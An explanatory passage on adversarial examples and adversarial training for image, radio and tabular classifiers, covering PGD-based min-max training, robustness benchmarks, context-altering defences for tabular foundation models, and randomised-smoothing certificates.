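In the radio study, white noise hardly affected the classifiers at powers where FGSM and PGD caused most packets to fail. In the hardest test, the error rate was 81.3 percentage points higher with the fixed pattern than with white noise of equal power. The surgical robots also worked almost as well with random noise as without it. Neither study compares the size of the perturbation with the noise that the equipment itself produces.

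Gopalakrishnan and Hailes give their attack budgets as signal-to-noise ratios, where the "noise" is the perturbation added by the attack. Their four budgets of 40, 20, 10 and 5 dB allow perturbations with 1%, 10%, 32% and 56% of the signal's l2 norm. On NTU-Fi, average success against activity recognition rose from 3.0% at the smallest budget to 64.8% at the largest. Because the largest budget allows a perturbation more than half the size of the signal, the average over all four budgets is a poor guide to how well a subtle attack works. They standardised the signals before the attack. If they computed the ratio on the standardised values, it compares the perturbation with the signal's variation, not with the power of a radio transmission.

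In the attack on car predictions, the attacker physically drives the altered path, so the sensors can report it correctly. But the constrained attack moved the observed positions by at most 0.15 m on average, and tracking errors of that size might obscure the pattern. Schumann and colleagues smoothed the recorded positions before attacking them, so adding realistic noise to the altered path would show whether the attack still works.

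A perturbation smaller than the noise in each reading can still be easy to detect over time. Suppose a pressure sensor has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, and an attacker shifts every reading up by 0.05 bar. A single altered reading looks ordinary. But the average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of 0.01 bar, so the shift is five standard deviations, provided the operator knows what the average should be. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would also have to limit the perturbation's average over longer periods, which adds another linear constraint to the projection.

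## Training models on the perturbed inputs

A defender can use the attack to improve the model. Adversarial training runs PGD on each small batch of training examples, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs, paired with their correct labels. PGD then uses the updated weights to perturb the next batch, so the model cannot memorise a fixed set of perturbed inputs.

Mądry and colleagues write this as a single problem, in which θ stands for the weights:

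minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is training. A cross-entropy loss below 0.69 means the correct label has probability above one half. If the true inner maximum for an input is below 0.69, no perturbation in S can change the model's answer.

### Which way to move the weights

Under certain conditions, Danskin's theorem justifies training with the gradient computed at the current worst perturbation, even though changing the weights can change which perturbation is worst. If a single perturbation gives the highest loss, the gradient of that maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss with the perturbation held fixed.

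Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and the attacker has two possible perturbations, with losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)². At θ = 0.5 the losses are 0.25 and 2.25, so the second perturbation is worse. The slope of its loss is 3, and a training step of 0.1 times the slope lowers θ to 0.2 and the worst loss to 1.44. If the attack had found only the first perturbation, the slope would be −1 and the same rule would raise θ to 0.6. The first loss would fall to 0.16, but the worst loss would rise to 2.56.

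The theorem requires a loss that changes smoothly with the weights and an attack that finds the true maximum. Neural networks usually violate the first condition because common components, such as units that replace negative values with zero, put kinks in the loss. PGD can violate the second by stopping at a local peak. Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never lands exactly on a kink, and that a local peak is the true maximum of some smaller region. But that region may leave out the most damaging perturbation, as in the example.

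They also state as a corollary that if the gradient at a worst perturbation is nonzero, a small step against it lowers the worst loss. This can fail when two perturbations tie for the highest loss. At θ = 0 both losses in the example are 1, with slopes of −2 and +2, so moving θ in either direction raises the maximum. Ties may be common in practice, since training lowers the highest peak until another is just as high. The main support for the method is therefore their experiments, in which the loss on freshly attacked training images fell steadily.

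A T-step attack adds T gradient computations to each weight update, so training with seven steps takes about eight times as much computation as usual. Mądry and colleagues did not use restarts during training because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

### The first robust networks

The 2017 results on CIFAR-10 show why the attack used in training needs several steps. The table gives the accuracy of a large network, in per cent, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale:

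| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| On FGSM images | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| On PGD images | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

The network trained on FGSM images classified attacked images better than unaltered ones, yet PGD fooled it every time. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the pattern of raised and lowered pixels can reveal that label. The network can learn to use this pattern instead of resisting the attack, a problem known as label leaking. Training on FGSM images works better at small budgets, where the loss is nearly linear and FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD.

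Robustness also required larger networks. A narrower version of the PGD-trained network reached 79.4% accuracy with no attack and 43.7% under a 20-step attack. On MNIST, very small networks that could learn the digits with ordinary training gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD.

The larger MNIST network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack. Mądry and colleagues found that only three of the 32 filters in its first layer were in use. Each passed on only the part of a pixel's brightness above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.4, for example, an attacker who brightens a black pixel to 0.3 does not change the filter's output. When the researchers built such features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled those networks on every test image.

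### The CIFAR-10 record and its price

AutoAttack later measured 44.0% robust accuracy for the 2017 CIFAR-10 network. Talluri gives 70.69% for a 2023 network by Wang and colleagues at the same budget of 8/255. By June 2026 that network had dropped to fifth on RobustBench, with a network by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues in first place, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Bartoldson's group had reported about 74% in 2024.

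Both groups used much larger networks and added millions of images generated by diffusion models to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% with further scaling. They estimated that people would reach a similar limit, because some perturbations of this size make the original label wrong.

Robust networks still make more mistakes on ordinary images. The robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) classify 82% to 94% of unaltered images correctly, compared with a median of 99.44% for the ten best ordinary models. Even at 94%, a robust model makes about ten times as many errors. Some of this gap comes from differences in architecture, but it is still 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points between directly matched architectures. The gap is smallest for the l2 budget of 0.5, where some robust models match the ordinary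 ones.

### Networks for tables

Simonetto and colleagues trained their five tabular networks on PGD examples and then attacked them with CAA, which combines a gradient attack with an evolutionary search. The robust accuracies again cover only the class an attacker would want to hide, so a network can score well by flagging almost everything. The last two columns therefore give each network's accuracy on all unaltered rows, taken from *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark that includes the same networks.

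| Data and network | CAA, ordinary training | CAA, adversarial training | All rows, no attack, ordinary training | All rows, no attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 8.9 | 56.7 | 94.0 | 93.1 |
| Phishing, STG | 58.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 86.2 |
| Phishing, TabNet | 11.0 | 91.8 | 94.6 | 70.0 |
| Credit, TabTransformer | 7.9 | 70.3 | 63.3 | 59.0 |
| Credit, RLN | 0.0 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 62.8 |
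| Credit, VIME | 2.4 | 10.4 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| Credit, STG | 53.6 | 12.1 | 64.6 | 78.8 |
| Credit, TabNet | 0.4 | 0.0 | 65.6 | 79.9 |

RLN on the credit data is the clearest success, since its robust accuracy rose from zero to 63.0% and its ordinary accuracy fell by just over one percentage point. TabNet's 91.8% on phishing addresses is much less impressive, because after adversarial training it flagged about 59% of legitimate addresses as phishing, compared with about 8% for the TabTransformer.

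After adversarial training on the credit data, TabNet's accuracy on unaltered defaulting loans fell from 67.4% to zero. The network predicted that every borrower would repay, which is correct for 79.9% of the loans, so its overall accuracy rose even though it no longer identified any defaults. STG's accuracy on defaulting loans also fell, to about one sixth.

Simonetto and colleagues do not explain these failures, but the small MNIST networks suggest a cause. No perturbation can change the answer of a model that ignores its input. If training gives two labels equal weight, a model that always assigns each a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 under any attack. When the attack raises the loss above 0.69 for every model training can find that uses its input, the constant model has the lowest loss. Tiny differences then determine which label it gives, which would fit TabNet's prediction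 of death for nearly every patient in the intensive-care data.

TabNet's design or training settings may also make it unusually prone to collapse. In Simonetto and colleagues' benchmark, it gave the same answer for every credit row in several runs with artificial rows added to the data but no adversarial training.

### More than 200 defended models

*Tabular Bench* uses more than 200 models to test seven defences: adversarial training and six ways of adding artificial rows. Five of the six use generators that learn to imitate the data. The sixth, Cutmix, takes half the columns from one row and the rest from another row of the same class. This can easily break relations between columns, for instance by pairing one loan's amount with another's instalment.

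Adding artificial rows made some networks much more robust when adversarial training alone had barely helped. VIME's robust accuracy on the credit data rose from 10.4% to 66.1% when adversarial training included rows from a generator called TVAE, and its overall accuracy fell only from 65.1% to 62.8%. No type of artificial row worked best for every dataset and network. Cutmix, the simplest type, gave the best robust accuracy in 7 of the 20 combinations.

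A model can still score well on the benchmark's robust accuracy by flagging too many inputs. A TabNet trained with artificial rows but without attacks scored 95.2% under CAA on phishing addresses, higher than the adversarially trained TabNet, but it also flagged about 77% of legitimate addresses. A defender who chose models by robust accuracy alone would pick it over far more useful detectors.

A fifth dataset describes 17,584 programs, some of them malicious, with 24,222 columns each. All the models tested on it kept at least 92% accuracy under attack, even those without a defence. This may be weak evidence of robustness, because an l2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over so many columns allows a change of only 0.003 in each, and the attack also has to satisfy rules that involve most of the columns.

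### Changing the examples instead of the weights

Tabular foundation models are large networks that have already learned from many artificial tables, so they need no training on the task at hand. The user gives them up to several thousand labelled rows, called the context, along with a new row to classify. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with CAA.

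The attack reduced TabPFNv2's accuracy from 59.7% to 9.0% on defaulting loans and from 97.1% to 25.2% on phishing addresses. TabICL did about as badly, although the gradient attack alone had limited effect on phishing addresses. CAPGD left TabICL with 82.9% accuracy there, while the full CAA left 20.2%. XGBoost was similarly fragile, with 10.3% accuracy on loans and 16.3% on phishing addresses.

These attacks assumed that the attacker knew the context. When the attacker had only a tenth of it, TabPFNv2 still scored 46.0% on the loan data. But keeping the context secret is not a dependable defence, because altered loan records built to fool VIME, a separate network, reduced TabPFNv2's score to 9.9%.

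Djilani and colleagues tried two defences. The first was ordinary adversarial training, which adjusts the weights. The second leaves the weights alone and changes the context:

1. Split the context rows into five parts.
2. Attack one part while the other four serve as context.
3. Put the altered rows back into the context, with their correct labels.
4. Repeat for each part, for up to 20 rounds, always starting the attack from the original rows so that changes do not build up beyond ε.

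The training attacks used ε = 0.3 and the tests used 0.5. The table shows accuracy under CAA, in per cent:

| Model and data | No defence | Weights, trained with CAA | Context, altered with CAPGD | Context, altered with CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, credit | 9.0 | 12.0 | 14.7 | 41.2 |
| TabPFNv2, phishing | 25.2 | 31.2 | 25.9 | 69.4 |
| TabPFNv2, intensive care | 30.8 | 31.1 | 42.5 | 51.5 |
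| TabICL, credit | 10.2 | 20.4 | 20.8 | 39.6 |
| TabICL, phishing | 20.2 | 22.6 | 31.0 | 75.6 |
| TabICL, intensive care | 30.5 | 32.2 | 50.3 | 54.7 |

Changing the context with CAA worked best in every row, and overall accuracy on unaltered data fell by at most about two points. The comparison with weight training may be unfair, because the researchers report only one learning rate, one millionth, which is very small. On the credit data, the best adversarially trained conventional networks still outperformed both foundation models.

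### Training trees on altered records

Decision trees have no useful gradient, so Rajhans and Khawarey used random search to generate the training examples. They added copies of training records altered at ε = 0.3, equal in number to a quarter of the training set, and retrained each model once. On the phishing data, XGBoost's Robustness Index under random search rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while its ordinary accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points.

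Part of XGBoost's original weakness may have come from where it placed its thresholds. Some tree programs put a threshold exactly at an observed value. If a yes/no column has its threshold at 1, lowering the value from 1 to 0.99 sends a "yes" down the "no" branch. Training on slightly altered values would move the threshold towards 0.5 and remove this weakness, though no real web page would have a value of 0.99 in that column. Rajhans and Khawarey instead attribute the improvement to a smoother division of the input space. Comparing the thresholds before and after retraining would help settle the question.

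The other results were weaker. On the UNSW-NB15 network data, Random Forest's index rose from 0.184 to 0.340, but the model still classified only 7% of records correctly at ε = 0.3. On the phishing data, its index fell from 0.769 to 0.720. Rajhans and Khawarey suspect that ε = 0.3 was too large for a model that was already moderately robust.

XGBoost on UNSW-NB15 also improved against two attacks not used in training, so its gain was not limited to random search. But the altered records came from an attack on the original model, whereas adversarial training attacks the model again after every update. Attacking and retraining the model several times would come closer to solving the min-max problem.

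### Attacks outside the training conditions

Critics object that adversarial training protects a model only under the conditions used in training. Maini and colleagues' l∞-trained model, for example, did poorly against l1 attacks. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network dropped sharply just beyond its training budget of 0.3. In *Tabular Bench*, an adversarially trained TabNet for detecting phishing addresses fell to 0% accuracy when the attack's l2 budget rose from 0.5 to 5.

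Defenders of the method can reply that the min-max problem only covers perturbations in S, and that whoever trains the model chooses S. S can include several norms or a larger budget, although enlarging it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Training on one attack can also protect against a different kind of search. The tabular networks in the earlier table were trained only on PGD examples, yet several became much more robust to CAA, which includes an evolutionary search.

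The reply does not cover TabPFNv2 on phishing addresses. With its context altered by CAPGD, the model kept 94.7% accuracy under CAPGD but only 25.9% under CAA, almost the same as with no defence. Both attacks had the same budget and rules, so the defence failed because CAPGD had not found the damaging rows, not because of the choice of S. The same thing happened in the one-weight example, where training on the wrong perturbation did not protect against the worse one.

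### Do impossible rows help?

Ordinary PGD produces many rows that describe impossible loans or web addresses. Training on such rows could still help, because a model that is correct throughout the ball is also correct on the valid rows inside it. In practice, a network may use much of its capacity on rows that no attacker can use, while the attack misses valid rows with a slightly lower loss.

In 2022, Salijona Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on unrealistic examples protects models as well as training on realistic ones, using text, botnet traffic and malware. Sometimes it did, but in other cases it helped only a little. Simonetto and colleagues later got mixed results on tables too. PGD training greatly improved TabTransformer and RLN against valid attacks on two datasets, but it hardly helped VIME on the credit data. They did not train the same networks on valid rows, so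 it is unclear how much better that would have worked.

Results on the foundation models suggest that, for training, a strong search matters at least as much as valid rows. CAPGD accounts for the rules that make a row valid, yet training on its output protected TabPFNv2 much less than training on CAA's output.

Even if impossible rows are useful for training, they are a poor test of robustness. *Tabular Bench* also ran attacks that ignored the relations between features, and counted any invalid result as a failed attack. Under this test, adversarial training appeared to make TabTransformer less robust, lowering its accuracy on phishing addresses from 82.5% to 57.8%. When the attack respected the relations, adversarial training raised accuracy from 8.9% to 56.7%.

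### Certified bounds

Robust accuracy is only an upper estimate, whereas a certified bound proves that no perturbation of a stated size can change the answer. Zaro's exact search gave such proofs for decision trees. For neural networks, one widely used method is randomised smoothing, developed by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues in 2019. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the model's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies, more than half, get that answer, no l2 perturbation shorter than

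σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, the certified distance is about 0.5. The program estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. It also covers only the stated norm and distance, and the certified answer may itself be wrong. For a table, a certificate for the whole ball covers every valid row inside it, but a model may fail to earn one because of rows that could never exist.
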